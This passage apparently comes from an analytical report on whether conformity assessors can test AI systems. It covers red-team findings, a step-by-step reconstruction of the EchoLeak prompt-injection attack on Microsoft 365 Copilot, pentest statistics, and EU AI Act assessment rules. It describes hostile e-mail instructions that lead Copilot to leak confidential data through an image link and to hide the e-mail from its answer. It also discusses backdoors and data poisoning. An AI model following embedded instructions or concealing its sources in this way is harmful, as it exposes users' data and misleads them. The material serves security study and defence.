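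Prompt injection through outside content remained the red team's most reliable way in. Once inside, testers often planted instructions in the agent's long-term memory, so one successful attack could affect later sessions. In other attacks, they added misleading material early in a session to bias the agent's later decisions, or raised their demands in small steps. Neither the misleading material nor any single step looked clearly abnormal, so detecting these attacks required examining the whole session, which most of the systems could not do. Testing the model alone would not have been enough to find these attacks.

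### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their e-mails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of an AI security company, found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May. The attack became public in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' own account, warns that the same technique may work on other assistants that look up documents.

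In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) use published material to reconstruct an attack in which the attacker only had to send an employee an e-mail. They match each step to familiar web flaws and to NIST's catalogue of security controls. They did not reproduce the attack or ask assessors to look for it, so the last column of the table below is an inference from their analysis.

| Step | Safeguard that failed or was missing | Would a conventional test have caught it? |
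|---|---|---|
| The e-mail contains instructions for Copilot, worded like a business request to the recipient | A filter for prompt injection | Probably not. The filter would have stopped the obvious wordings a tester might try |
| Copilot retrieves the e-mail later, while answering a question about internal files | A barrier between outside and internal content | Probably, in a review of data flows, though the owner might have defended it as a feature |
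| Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential data into a web address in its answer | A filter that removed outside links but missed one way of writing them | Yes, if the tester thought of making Copilot write links |
| The address belongs to an image, so the user's program tries to load it without a click | A list of approved sites, which blocked the attacker's own site | Yes. Web testers know that images can carry data out |
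| The address goes through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which passes the request on to the attacker | The same list, which trusted a service that would fetch outside addresses | Yes. This resembles server-side request forgery |
| Copilot leaves the e-mail out of its answer, as instructed | A visible record of the sources behind an answer | Partly. An auditor could ask whether the logs record them |

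Conventional skills cover most of the second half of the attack. Reddy and Gujral expect ordinary measures, such as a stricter list of approved sites, to stop the automatic leak even if the injection succeeds. They do not expect marking outside text as untrusted to be enough by itself.

A tester would still have had trouble seeing how serious the individual flaws were. A Teams service that fetches outside addresses looks like a minor problem if nobody can put secrets into the address, and so does a gap in the link filter if only Copilot writes the links and it acts only for the user. Both flaws are serious because a stranger's e-mail can control what Copilot writes. A conventional assessor who did not know this might have reported two low-priority findings and missed the leak.

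Searching vulnerability lists would not have helped with EchoLeak, because its public entry, CVE-2025-32711, appeared only after the fix, and customers had no update to install. The fix closed one route of attack, but a model that cannot reliably separate data from instructions can still be misled by other wordings.

Microsoft 365 Copilot received a certificate while the flaw was still open. Bell (2025) announced it in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* on 25 March, about two months after Aim Labs reported the flaw. Mastermind, an accredited certification body, issued the certificate. According to Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, the standard covers an organisation's system for managing AI, meaning its policies, objectives and processes. The auditor could therefore have been right to issue the certificate, because a well-managed organisation can have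 a serious flaw in its product. Microsoft repaired this one before any known attack, but a customer who took the certificate as evidence that Copilot could resist a hostile e-mail would have been mistaken.

Copilot has since passed again. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that the 2026 audit found no departures from the standard and suggested no improvements. The audit covered areas such as governance, risk assessment, data management and human oversight. Customers who want their own use of Copilot certified still have to hire an assessor to examine their organisation and how they have configured the product.

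### What penetration testers report

EchoLeak is one case, and penetration-testing companies have records of many more. The most detailed published figures come from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests and so benefits if AI products look dangerous and human testers look necessary. Its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) lists the most common findings from its 2024 tests of AI applications as SQL injection (19.4 per cent), insecure handling of the model's output (14.5 per cent), prompt injection (11.5 per cent) and stored cross-site scripting (9.7 per cent). SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting are classic web flaws, and insecure output handling is a new form of an old one.

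In Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), prompt injection accounts for 37.6 per cent of findings and insecure output handling for 10.2 per cent. Another 4 per cent concern excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs. Working penetration testers now report prompt injection often, so many of them can evidently recognise it.

The increase has at least three possible explanations. Prompt injection may have become more common as companies connected models to more of their data. Testers may have become better at finding it, in which case the 2024 tests missed a great deal. The figures are also shares of findings, so prompt injection's share could have risen because developers fixed SQL injection flaws. Only tests on systems with known flaws could distinguish between these explanations.

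The *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), by the research firm Cyentia Institute, draws on Cobalt's records of more than 16,500 tests of all kinds over five years. Testers rated 32 per cent of findings in AI applications as high risk, compared with 12 per cent across all tests. Cyentia did the analysis independently, but the data and risk ratings came from Cobalt. Companies also choose which applications to have tested, and may pick the AI products that worry them most.

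Clients resolved 38 per cent of the high-risk findings in AI applications, up from 21 per cent a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollman, attributes this largely to problems inside models that security staff often cannot fix themselves. If he is right, a report that only recommends fixing the model is of little use to most clients, who rent the model from somebody else. They need the assessor to say which permissions to remove or which data to keep away from it.

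Cobalt also argues that automated scanners fail at prompt injection because they send one message at a time, while real attacks often take several. This is true of simple scanners, but not of tools like PyRIT, which can write each message in response to the last reply, or of the automated search that did about as well as a capable individual in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

### Scoring attacks on language models

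After finding several flaws, an assessor has to tell the client which to fix first. The usual method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The assessor answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attack works over a network, whether it is difficult, and whether the attacker needs an account or a victim's help. The assessor also answers questions about how badly the attack harms the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

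Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three other scoring systems to 56 published attacks on language models, eight of each of seven types, including prompt injection, poisoning and training data extraction. Three language models answered the scoring questions for each attack. The researchers averaged the answers, reviewed the reasoning, and then measured how much the answers varied.

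Many of the ratings barely varied. For 55 of the 56 attacks, the attacker's route to the target was rated "network". Of the eight evasion attacks, which alter text so that a model gets it wrong, five had a CVSS score of 7.5 and three had 5.9. The scores differed only because the models doing the rating had judged some of the attacks easy and others difficult. Another system, SSVC, tells the owner how urgently to act. It gave its most urgent rating to 35 of the 40 attacks in five of the categories, which is little help to a client who can fix only a few flaws this month.

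Scores like these omit what a client most needs to know. If one hostile e-mail gets a pass from the visitor assistant every time and another succeeds once in 70 attempts, CVSS can only rate the second attack as difficult, not record its success rate. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest adding success rates, including the chance that repeated attempts eventually work. For a data-poisoning attack, the attack vector "network" also doesn't show where in the supply chain the attacker got access, which the owner would need to know to prevent another.

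The study exaggerates the problem in some respects, because averaging three sets of answers pulls extreme scores towards the middle and removes some of the variation the researchers were looking for. CVSS scores for poisoning and backdoor attacks still ranged from 5.3 to 9.3. The researchers checked the models by having them score nine older software flaws, and the CVSS answers matched the official ones exactly for seven. But those official scores were public, so the models may have seen them in training, whereas new attacks have no published scores.

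A more important limitation is that the models scored general techniques, whereas assessors score flaws in particular systems. The technique behind EchoLeak would leak nothing from an assistant with no access to private files. If the assistant had full access, it would leak everything the user can read. An assessor who knows the system can answer the confidentiality question differently in the two cases. The results therefore show that a score based only on the name of the attack is nearly useless. An assessor can avoid this problem by scoring the consequences in the client's own system and reporting the number of attempts and successes next to the score.

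### Flaws that nobody reports

All this evidence comes from flaws that someone found and chose to disclose. EchoLeak is well known because Aim Labs published it. If a criminal had found it first, they would have kept it secret, and the victims might have seen only a broken image. Clients of penetration-testing companies usually keep their reports private, so outsiders see only totals and a few anonymized examples.

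The bias is much stronger for data poisoning and backdoors. Prompt injection leaves a message that investigators can read and send again, but the victim of a backdoor may mistake a wrong answer for one of the model's ordinary errors. In Cobalt's 2025 survey of 450 security staff, 42 per cent named the poisoning or theft of data and models as a concern, but neither was among the seven most common findings in the company's 2024 tests.

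The lack of reported poisoning cases could mean that poisoning is rare or that penetration tests do not detect it. If testers have a 1 per cent chance of noticing the backdoor in each backdoored system, they could test 100 such systems and still have a 37 per cent chance of finding no backdoors. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that backdoors are rare, and no evidence that testers would have recognised one.

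## What surveys and interviews say about assessors' skills

Penetration testers report almost no backdoors. Asking them what they know and what they test for is one way to learn whether they would recognise one. Researchers have asked such questions since at least 2020, but mostly to people who build or defend AI systems and rarely to people who assess them.

### Studies from 2020 to 2023

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. The introduction says that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their models, but the detailed findings give 22 of the 25 that answered the question.

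All 28 organisations knew the Security Development Lifecycle, the usual procedure for building conventional software securely, and ten were cybersecurity firms. Yet experience with ordinary software had evidently not taught most of them about attacks on models, and in one respect it misled them. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular machine-learning libraries could already withstand such attacks, but a sound library does not protect against poisoned data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the analysts were used to ordinary software, where they could expect a library from Google or Facebook to have gone through security testing.

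When asked which attack would harm them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. Good tools exist for testing against adversarial examples, but an assessor's tests provide weak evidence about poisoning.

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 15 people at European start-ups. Each participant described a project, drew the steps from data to finished model, and explained where an attacker might interfere. Many confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems. For example, a participant might start with adversarial examples and end up discussing cryptographic keys. Most had studied machine learning, but fewer than half had studied security. Participants also tended to consider the whole workflow, whereas academic researchers usually study one model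 in isolation. That broader view would help an assessor, since attacks like EchoLeak depend on how a model connects to other software.

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through a freelancing website, to find out why companies did so little about attacks on machine-learning models. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and none monitored their models for attacks afterwards. Their employers hardly ever required them to learn about the subject, and most of the available material was in research papers. Responsibility for defending models was often unclear, and security teams and machine-learning teams rarely talked to each other.

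A conventional auditor can find some of these problems by asking both teams who is responsible for defending the model and comparing the answers. But if nobody has tested the model, the auditor has no test records to examine, and someone has to run the tests.

The largest of these early studies, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 139 practitioners. Of these, 82 per cent reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5 per cent of security, and 28.7 per cent of attacks on machine learning. The last figure is probably too high for practitioners in general, because Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through online communities, including one for a toolkit used to attack and defend models. Nine people they approached also declined to take part because they knew too little, had never come across the topic, or thought it irrelevant to their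 work.

The percentages imply that 25 of the 48 people who reported security knowledge also reported knowledge of attacks on machine learning, compared with 15 of the other 91. But 42 of the 48 also knew machine learning, so the comparison provides little evidence about assessors who know only conventional security.

Grosse and colleagues also found that people who reported knowing more about these attacks worried about them more. An assessor who reports no concerns about an AI system may therefore have found it sound, or may not know what to worry about.

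### What has changed since

None of these studies included questions about prompt injection, which now ranks first among the flaws found in Cobalt's tests of AI applications. At the time, companies had not yet connected language models to their e-mail and files on a large scale. The early findings are more useful for judging what security staff know about poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples, on which there is little newer evidence. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed eight professionals who had worked with neural networks, seven of them with the convolutional networks often used for images. Only four of the eight saw potential security problems in such networks, although adversarial examples work well against them. Some participants signed up at a 2023 conference, so this 2026 paper partly describes an earlier period.

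Red teaming of generative AI has also become a job in its own right. *Organization Matters (2025)* describes interviews with 17 people in China who did this work or were close to it, all of whom had dealt with harmful AI-generated content. The researchers excluded two people who tested AI in textile factories because their work concerned defective cloth, not the effect of AI-generated content on users. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice (2026)* covers another 22 practitioners, including some students, and examines how they build and reuse collections of test prompts and how they classify harms.

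A client who hires an "AI red teamer" to check the office building could therefore get someone who is good at making a chatbot produce insults but has never examined a training set. Only two of the 17 people interviewed in China worked for independent red-teaming companies, the employers most like a conformity assessment body.

### Using AI and testing AI

The surveys from 2025 and 2026 are much larger, and the organisations behind them have a commercial interest in the subject. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers 536 security and IT practitioners and a separate group of 57 senior security leaders. SANS sells security training, including a course on penetration testing of AI systems, and the survey had 14 sponsors, including Microsoft and Google (SANS, 2026). *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), which SANS produced with its certification arm GIAC, is based on 947 respondents.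 ISC2, which certifies security professionals, surveyed 16,029 people in July and August 2025 for *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025). The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reports on a survey of 380 professionals by the Information Systems Security Association and the research firm Omdia.

All four organisations, or their sponsors or members, benefit when employers worry about skills. But the main difficulty for this question is that "AI skills" can mean either using AI to attack an ordinary network or testing whether an AI system withstands attack.

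| Survey | Who answered | Result | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromiley | 536 practitioners | 61% use AI in red-team work, up from 33% in 2025 | Using AI |
| Cybersecurity Dive | 380 professionals | Half of AI users apply it to penetration testing and vulnerability scanning | Using AI |
| ISC2 | 16,029 professionals | 42% name using AI to detect and respond to threats as a key skill | Using AI |
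| ISC2 | Same | 35% name defending AI models from attack as a key skill | Securing AI |
| ISC2 | Same | 22% are learning to audit the security and integrity of AI systems | Testing AI |
| Bromiley | 536 practitioners | 30% name AI security assessments and penetration testing as part of their governance work | Probably testing AI |
| SANS | 947 respondents, mostly managers | 23% have created or filled posts for AI red team specialists | Unclear |

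The rise from 33 to 61 per cent does not show that more testers can evaluate a machine learning model. The benefits Bromiley's respondents mentioned most were more realistic simulated attacks and help with writing up remedies for the flaws they found, and a tester can get both while testing only ordinary networks.

The 30 per cent figure is more relevant because it comes from a question about how security teams govern their organisation's own AI. The percentages Bromiley lists for the four activities in this question add up to 91, which suggests that each respondent picked one. If so, some who picked another activity may also test AI, and the share who do some testing may be higher than 30 per cent. The answers do not distinguish between running an attack library once and spending a month looking for backdoors.

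Job titles are also ambiguous. An "AI red team specialist" may attack AI systems or use AI to attack other things. In the SANS workforce survey, 28 per cent of respondents had created no AI security posts, and 38 per cent of organisations gave comprehensive AI security training to all staff or to their security team. Training for all staff may cover little more than not pasting customer records into a chatbot.

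The same ambiguity affects reports of attacks. Bromiley asked which "AI-enabled attack techniques" people had seen, and 42 per cent chose adversarial attacks on AI models. Such attacks don't require the attacker to use AI, so some respondents may have read the option as any attack in which AI played a part. A year earlier, ISC2 asked about specific events, and only 11 per cent had encountered data poisoning and 9 per cent the theft of a model. Attacks may have increased between the two surveys, but the questions were worded too differently to measure by how much.

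Survey answers can also depend on the respondent's role. Bromiley asked leaders and practitioners the same question, and 50 per cent of leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36 per cent of practitioners. Only 57 leaders took part, so even if both groups were random samples, the real gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 28 percentage points. The gap is still a reason for caution about the workforce survey, because 72 per cent of its respondents were security leaders or managers, who know that a post exists but may not know whether the person in it can find a poisoned model. Another 16 per cent worked in human resources or training.

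Fifty-four per cent of the practitioners Bromiley surveyed said there were no established frameworks for AI audits, about the same as the year before, although auditors had been certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including Microsoft for Copilot, for more than a year. Respondents may not have heard of the standard, or may have meant that there is no established way to audit a model, which the standard does not cover. Among organisations that assess their suppliers' AI risks, 47 per cent also trusted suppliers to manage those risks without an audit. Bromiley suspects that many of the assessments amount to filling in forms. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues encountered a similar assumption that a large company's library must be safe.

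Demand for training is high. In Bromiley's survey, 73 per cent of practitioners said AI had changed what their team needed to learn, up from 51 per cent in 2025. ISC2 found that 17 per cent of professionals already had a qualification focused on AI and 53 per cent planned to get one. The main barriers to training are lack of time and money, named by 60 and 54 per cent of respondents to the workforce survey. ISC2 also reports that 22 per cent of professionals were dissatisfied because their employer expected them to cover security work outside their expertise. A network tester would be in this position if their firm accepted a contract to assess a language model.

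### Notified bodies and laboratories

No published survey seems to cover whether accredited laboratories or certification auditors can test a model for the four vulnerabilities. The closest evidence is about the notified bodies that assess medical devices in the EU, and many of these devices now contain AI.

Team-NB, the association of these bodies, surveys its members every year. All 41 members contributed data to *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), and the questionnaire again included questions about AI (Team-NB, 2026). By the end of 2025 the members had issued 17,260 certificates under the current device regulations, but half of them had issued 68 or fewer, so many assessors have probably seen only a few AI devices.

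The association's position paper, *European Artificial Intelligence Act (2025)*, argues that notified bodies and manufacturers already have substantial expertise and expects the difficulties of assessing AI devices to be administrative and legal. The notified bodies are judging their own skills, and their experience is mainly in safety and performance. An assessor who can tell whether a model misses too many tumours in ordinary scans may not know how to check whether someone planted a trigger that makes it miss one.

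Six months later, in a submission to the European Commission, Team-NB (2025) complained about the rising cost of keeping specialists qualified as the law requires, and questioned how detailed the requirements needed to be. Both statements serve the members' interest in lighter rules, but both may be true, since a body can employ good specialists and still find it expensive to document their qualifications.

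Outsiders are less confident. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a review of published articles, reports that several authors see a shortage of notified bodies able to assess AI devices. Some also doubt whether the authorities supervising the market know enough to judge the quality of training data. These are opinions, and nobody tested the assessors. A shortage could also come from slow official appointments or too few staff, rather than a lack of skill among existing assessors.

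Better surveys will be hard to carry out. *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* describes a questionnaire on a less sensitive subject, the conditions that bodies attach to certificates. Only 13 of 40 bodies replied, even though the researchers sent repeated invitations and offered interviews as an alternative. If a similar survey asked about backdoor testing and all 13 respondents said they could do it, the true number could still be anywhere from 13 to 40, because the bodies that did not reply might be the ones that could not do it.

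Interviewers can introduce a similar bias when they choose whom to include. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI (2024)* is based on 15 interviews with people from Germany, Austria and Switzerland who knew about both AI certification and methods for explaining a model's decisions. It excludes two more interviews because the participants lacked expertise in one of these fields. That was sensible for a study of whether explanations help certifiers, but a study of assessors' competence would need to include those people.

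### Applying the findings to conformity assessors

The findings about security staff apply better to penetration testers, who come from the same labour market and often move between in-house teams and assessment firms, than to auditors and laboratory evaluators. The four largest groups in Bromiley's survey were managers, security analysts or administrators, architects, and staff who monitor networks for attacks. Only five of the 139 participants in the study by Grosse and colleagues were auditors. If two of them had known about attacks on machine learning, the true share of auditors who knew could have been anything from 5 to 85 per cent.

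Conformity assessors may know more than the average security employee, because accreditation bodies check their competence before they start work. They may also know less about new attacks, because they follow written methods and many never have to respond to a break-in. The surveys don't show which effect is larger, so there is no sound basis for applying the table's 22 or 30 per cent to assessors. The lack of time is more likely to apply to assessors too, since an assessor whose employer bills by the day loses income for every day spent on a course.

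Self-reported skill is a weak measure in any profession. As a safeguard, Grosse and colleagues added an invented attack to the list that participants rated. A survey of assessors could do the same, and could also ask when each person last tested a client's system for poisoning, which method they used, and what they reported. Respondents who claim experience with the invented attack have probably exaggerated their other skills, and those who cannot name a method of testing for poisoning have probably never done it.

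## What laws, accreditation rules and standards require assessors to know

Besides surveys of what assessors believe they know, there are laws and standards that set out what assessors must know before others may rely on their conclusions. A conformity assessment body will usually pay for the training these texts require, but has little commercial reason to pay for more.

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a consolidated version of the amended Act.

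### The attacks in Article 15

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers (the companies that develop the systems and put them on the market) must take measures against attacks specific to AI: tampering with training data or with ready-made components used in training, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The list also includes the catch-all "model flaws".

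Article 15 names data poisoning and adversarial examples, but not prompt injection or backdoors. A lawyer could argue that it covers prompt injection by hostile e-mail, since the e-mail is an input designed to make the model err. Most backdoors come in through poisoned data or a ready-made model, which the list also covers. The loan company in the work of Goldwasser and colleagues is a harder case, because it trained the model and planted the backdoor itself. Article 15 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system, and a provider is not a third party to its own product, so an assessor who follows the wording closely may never ask whether the provider can be trusted.

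Article 15 also sets no pass mark. It requires security measures to suit the circumstances and the risks, so an assessor who has measured an attack success rate has no figure in the Act to compare it with. But the provider must state in the instructions for use what level of cybersecurity it tested for, which gives the assessor a claim to check.

The provider's technical file is more useful for assessing some attacks than others. Annex IV requires a description of where the training data came from and how the provider labelled and cleaned it, along with signed test reports. An auditor can use this to ask who could have mislabelled photographs of an accomplice. The only security information the annex requires is the "cybersecurity measures put in place", so a provider could list a prompt-injection filter without describing any attempt to get past it.

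### Which systems reach a notified body

Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment under the AI Act, and in many cases the provider carries it out alone.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the official standards and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
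| Other listed uses, such as education, employment and critical infrastructure | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, where product law calls for an outside assessor | Usually the notified body for that product | 2 August 2028 |

The official standards are mainly harmonised standards, which are European standards whose references the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that a system built to such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Until harmonised standards exist, every provider of a biometric system in the first row needs an outside assessment. Once they exist, a provider that follows them in full no longer needs one, so notified bodies may get less biometric work just as the standards make that work easier to do well. For systems meant for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities,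 a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

The recruiter's model that scores CVs falls in the second row. No outside assessor has to check whether a candidate can hide an instruction in a CV, although careful design protects this kind of system least. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to these uses, but it must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity to do it.

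Probably none of the office building's AI systems would need assessment by a notified body under the AI Act. The Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. Employees who stop at a turnstile and face the camera are actively involved, so the gate probably falls outside the definition. Using the same model to scan everyone who crosses the lobby would probably fall within it. The visitor assistant does not fit any of the Act's high-risk uses.

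The amendment postponed these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028.

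A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but planned changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider documented them at the start. An assessor might therefore examine a clean face-recognition model in January, and the clerk's mislabelled photographs might poison it at a planned retraining in April without requiring a new assessment. The provider must report any change that could affect compliance, but it can't report photographs it doesn't know about. The notified body's best chance of noticing the poisoning is through its periodic audits of the provider and any further tests it may run on the system.

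### What notified bodies must know

Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to have permanent access to enough technical and scientific staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI systems, of data, and of the requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include Article 15, so staff must know something about data poisoning and adversarial examples. But the Act sets no examination, practical test or minimum amount of experience, so someone who has only read about poisoning attacks could claim the required knowledge.

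A notified body can also subcontract work to people with the necessary skill, if the provider agrees and the subcontractor meets the same requirements. The notified body remains fully responsible for the work and must be competent enough to judge it. A body of conventional assessors could therefore hire a specialist to search for backdoors, provided that someone on its own staff understood how much confidence to place in a search that found none. Independence rules limit the choice of specialists, since people who carry out assessments may not be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, or act as consultants to those who are.

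The body needs the most judgement when deciding whether to run its own tests. Under Annex VII, the procedure for outside assessment, it examines the technical file, may ask the provider for more evidence or tests, and runs its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. If a provider reports that a fixed set of known attacks never worked, an assessor who knows about adaptive attacks would start testing, while one who does not would accept the report. The procedure depends on the assessor recognising a weak test, so it gives less protection when the assessor knows little about such attacks.

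The final text also keeps the 2024 draft's rule that an assessment body may access the model's weights only as a last resort and on a reasoned request. To make a convincing request, the assessor has to explain why querying the model cannot reveal a backdoor.

### Designation by type of system

A notified body may assess only the types of AI system for which a member state has designated it. The amendment added Annex XIV, which lists these types by code.

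| Codes | What they cover |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI in products under a particular law, such as toys, lifts or medical devices |
| AIB 0201 to 0203 | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition |
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 to 0205 | Machine learning on structured data, signals and audio, text, or images and video, and systems that learn from their environment |
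| AIH 0301 | Generative AI that works with a single type of data |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging AI, including agentic AI |

The codes sort systems by product, use, data type or technology, and none refers to a security skill. A body designated for images and video may be excellent at measuring how often a model misses a tumour but not know how to design glasses that fool a face-recognition model. If two bodies have the same code, a provider can't tell from it which could find a poisoned model.

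Sorting by data type is still useful, since backdoor detection methods built for images do not transfer easily to text. The separate code for agentic AI also makes sense, because the harm from prompt injection depends on what a system can do. But the categories can be hard to apply. If the visitor assistant were a high-risk system, it could count as generative AI because it writes text, or as agentic AI because it books appointments and issues passes. An assessor who treated it only as a text generator might neglect its permissions.

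The Commission can amend Annex XIV without a new law, so it could fairly easily pair these codes with evidence of security skill.

Each member state has a notifying authority that appoints and monitors assessment bodies. Its staff need expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law, but the listed examples don't include security. The Commission and other member states have two weeks to object to an appointment if the body applied with an accreditation certificate, and two months if it had none and submitted other documents instead. The Commission must also investigate when there is reason to doubt a body's competence, but a missed backdoor would rarely raise such doubt, because it would usually go unnoticed.

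### Slow appointments

The rules for appointing notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but implementation has lagged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives delays in standards and in national conformity assessment frameworks as a reason for the amendment. In consultations before its proposal, the European Commission had heard of delays in designating conformity assessment bodies. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that would designate bodies for AI medical devices.

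BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* describes DEKRA, a German testing and certification company, as the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems under the Act. A member state must still notify an accredited body to the Commission before it is designated. None of these accounts gives the number of designated bodies. The Commission must publish a list of them and the activities each may carry out, which is the list to consult before signing a contract.

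Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices have a shorter route to assessing the AI in those products. They may do so if an authority has checked their independence and AI knowledge, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin. A single application can cover both laws where the product law allows it. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the authority checking their knowledge of AI security might then be one whose expertise is in medical devices.

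### What accreditation covers

Most bodies will try to show their competence through accreditation, and four general standards set its requirements. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues at the German Accreditation Body, writing in a personal capacity, explain which standard applies to which activity.

| Standard | What it lets a body assess | What the body could do at the office building |
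|---|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 17065 | Products, services and processes, for certification | Examine the gate's design and test evidence and decide on a certificate |
| EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Management systems | Audit how the supplier controls changes to its photograph archive |
| EN ISO/IEC 17020 | Items that need inspection and professional judgement | Inspect the gate as installed |
| EN ISO/IEC 17025 | Samples or products in a testing or calibration laboratory | Measure how often the gate opens for strangers |

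The choice of standard matters because a body accredited only for management systems has not shown that it can assess a technical product, and an inspection body has not shown that it can audit a management system. The European association of accreditation bodies recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065 for outside assessments under Annex VII, because those assessments cover the product's technical file as well as the organisation. Where a product law relies on an audit of the manufacturer's quality system, the association recommends EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 but adds that the auditors must know the product well enough to make professional judgements about it.

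Jacobs and colleagues conclude that these requirements suit the AI Act. They checked the product laws one by one, including three procedures for which the recommended standard covers only inspection. Two of these procedures cover products that are not high-risk under the Act, and the third always comes with an assessment under EN ISO/IEC 17065. This detailed check makes their argument stronger than a general assurance that existing rules are enough. They work for an organisation that accredits bodies under these standards, but the evidence about assessors does not contradict them on this point.

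Their conclusion is about whether a body has the right kind of competence, organisational or technical, for the procedure. It does not establish whether the body's staff can find a poisoned model, because general standards do not list the technical subjects an assessor must master in each field. In CEN-CENELEC's five levels, the rules for particular sectors and schemes provide that detail. The general standards can therefore be sound even if the rules that would cover backdoors are missing. Jacobs and colleagues say that an adequate assessment also depends on technical standards that were still pending when they wrote.

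Jacobs and colleagues were much more critical of the procedures. In its original form, the AI Act let some manufacturers have an AI product examined without any audit of their quality system. This is a weakness because a model can change after the examination, and only an audit shows how the manufacturer handles such changes. The Commission's proposed amendment would have required the audit but dropped the rules on examining the product's technical file and running tests. Jacobs and colleagues warned that, where a product law relied on quality assurance alone, the assessor could then approve an AI system without testing or inspecting it.

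Lawmakers appear to have avoided both. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated version, Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality system, keeps the provisions on the technical file, further tests and access to the model, and adds periodic surveillance. A lift manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI component will therefore face questions about its organisation and the component.

Microsoft 365 Copilot received a management-system certificate while the EchoLeak vulnerability was still open. The final rule prevents a repeat only if the assessor can use the technical part. An auditor accredited under EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 may have the required product knowledge of lifts or radio equipment and still know little about attacks on models. The same article lets manufacturers avoid an outside assessor where product law allows it, but they must then apply harmonised standards or common specifications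 covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

A high-risk AI system can also meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Under Article 42(3) of the amended AI Act, a system that fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

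The three conditions are that the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, that the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet them too, and that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. Data poisoning and adversarial examples remain relevant because of the last condition, and according to a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers should consider such attacks in their risk assessments. The essential requirements cover ordinary software security, such as access control, secure default settings and security updates.

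Products should also reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. An assessor can check an outdated video library for these, but the requirement is much harder to apply to a language model, whose weakness to prompt injection is well known, sometimes exploitable and possibly permanent. The assessor has to judge whether the surrounding software limits the damage enough for the weakness not to count, and conventional experience with fixable flaws does not develop that judgement.

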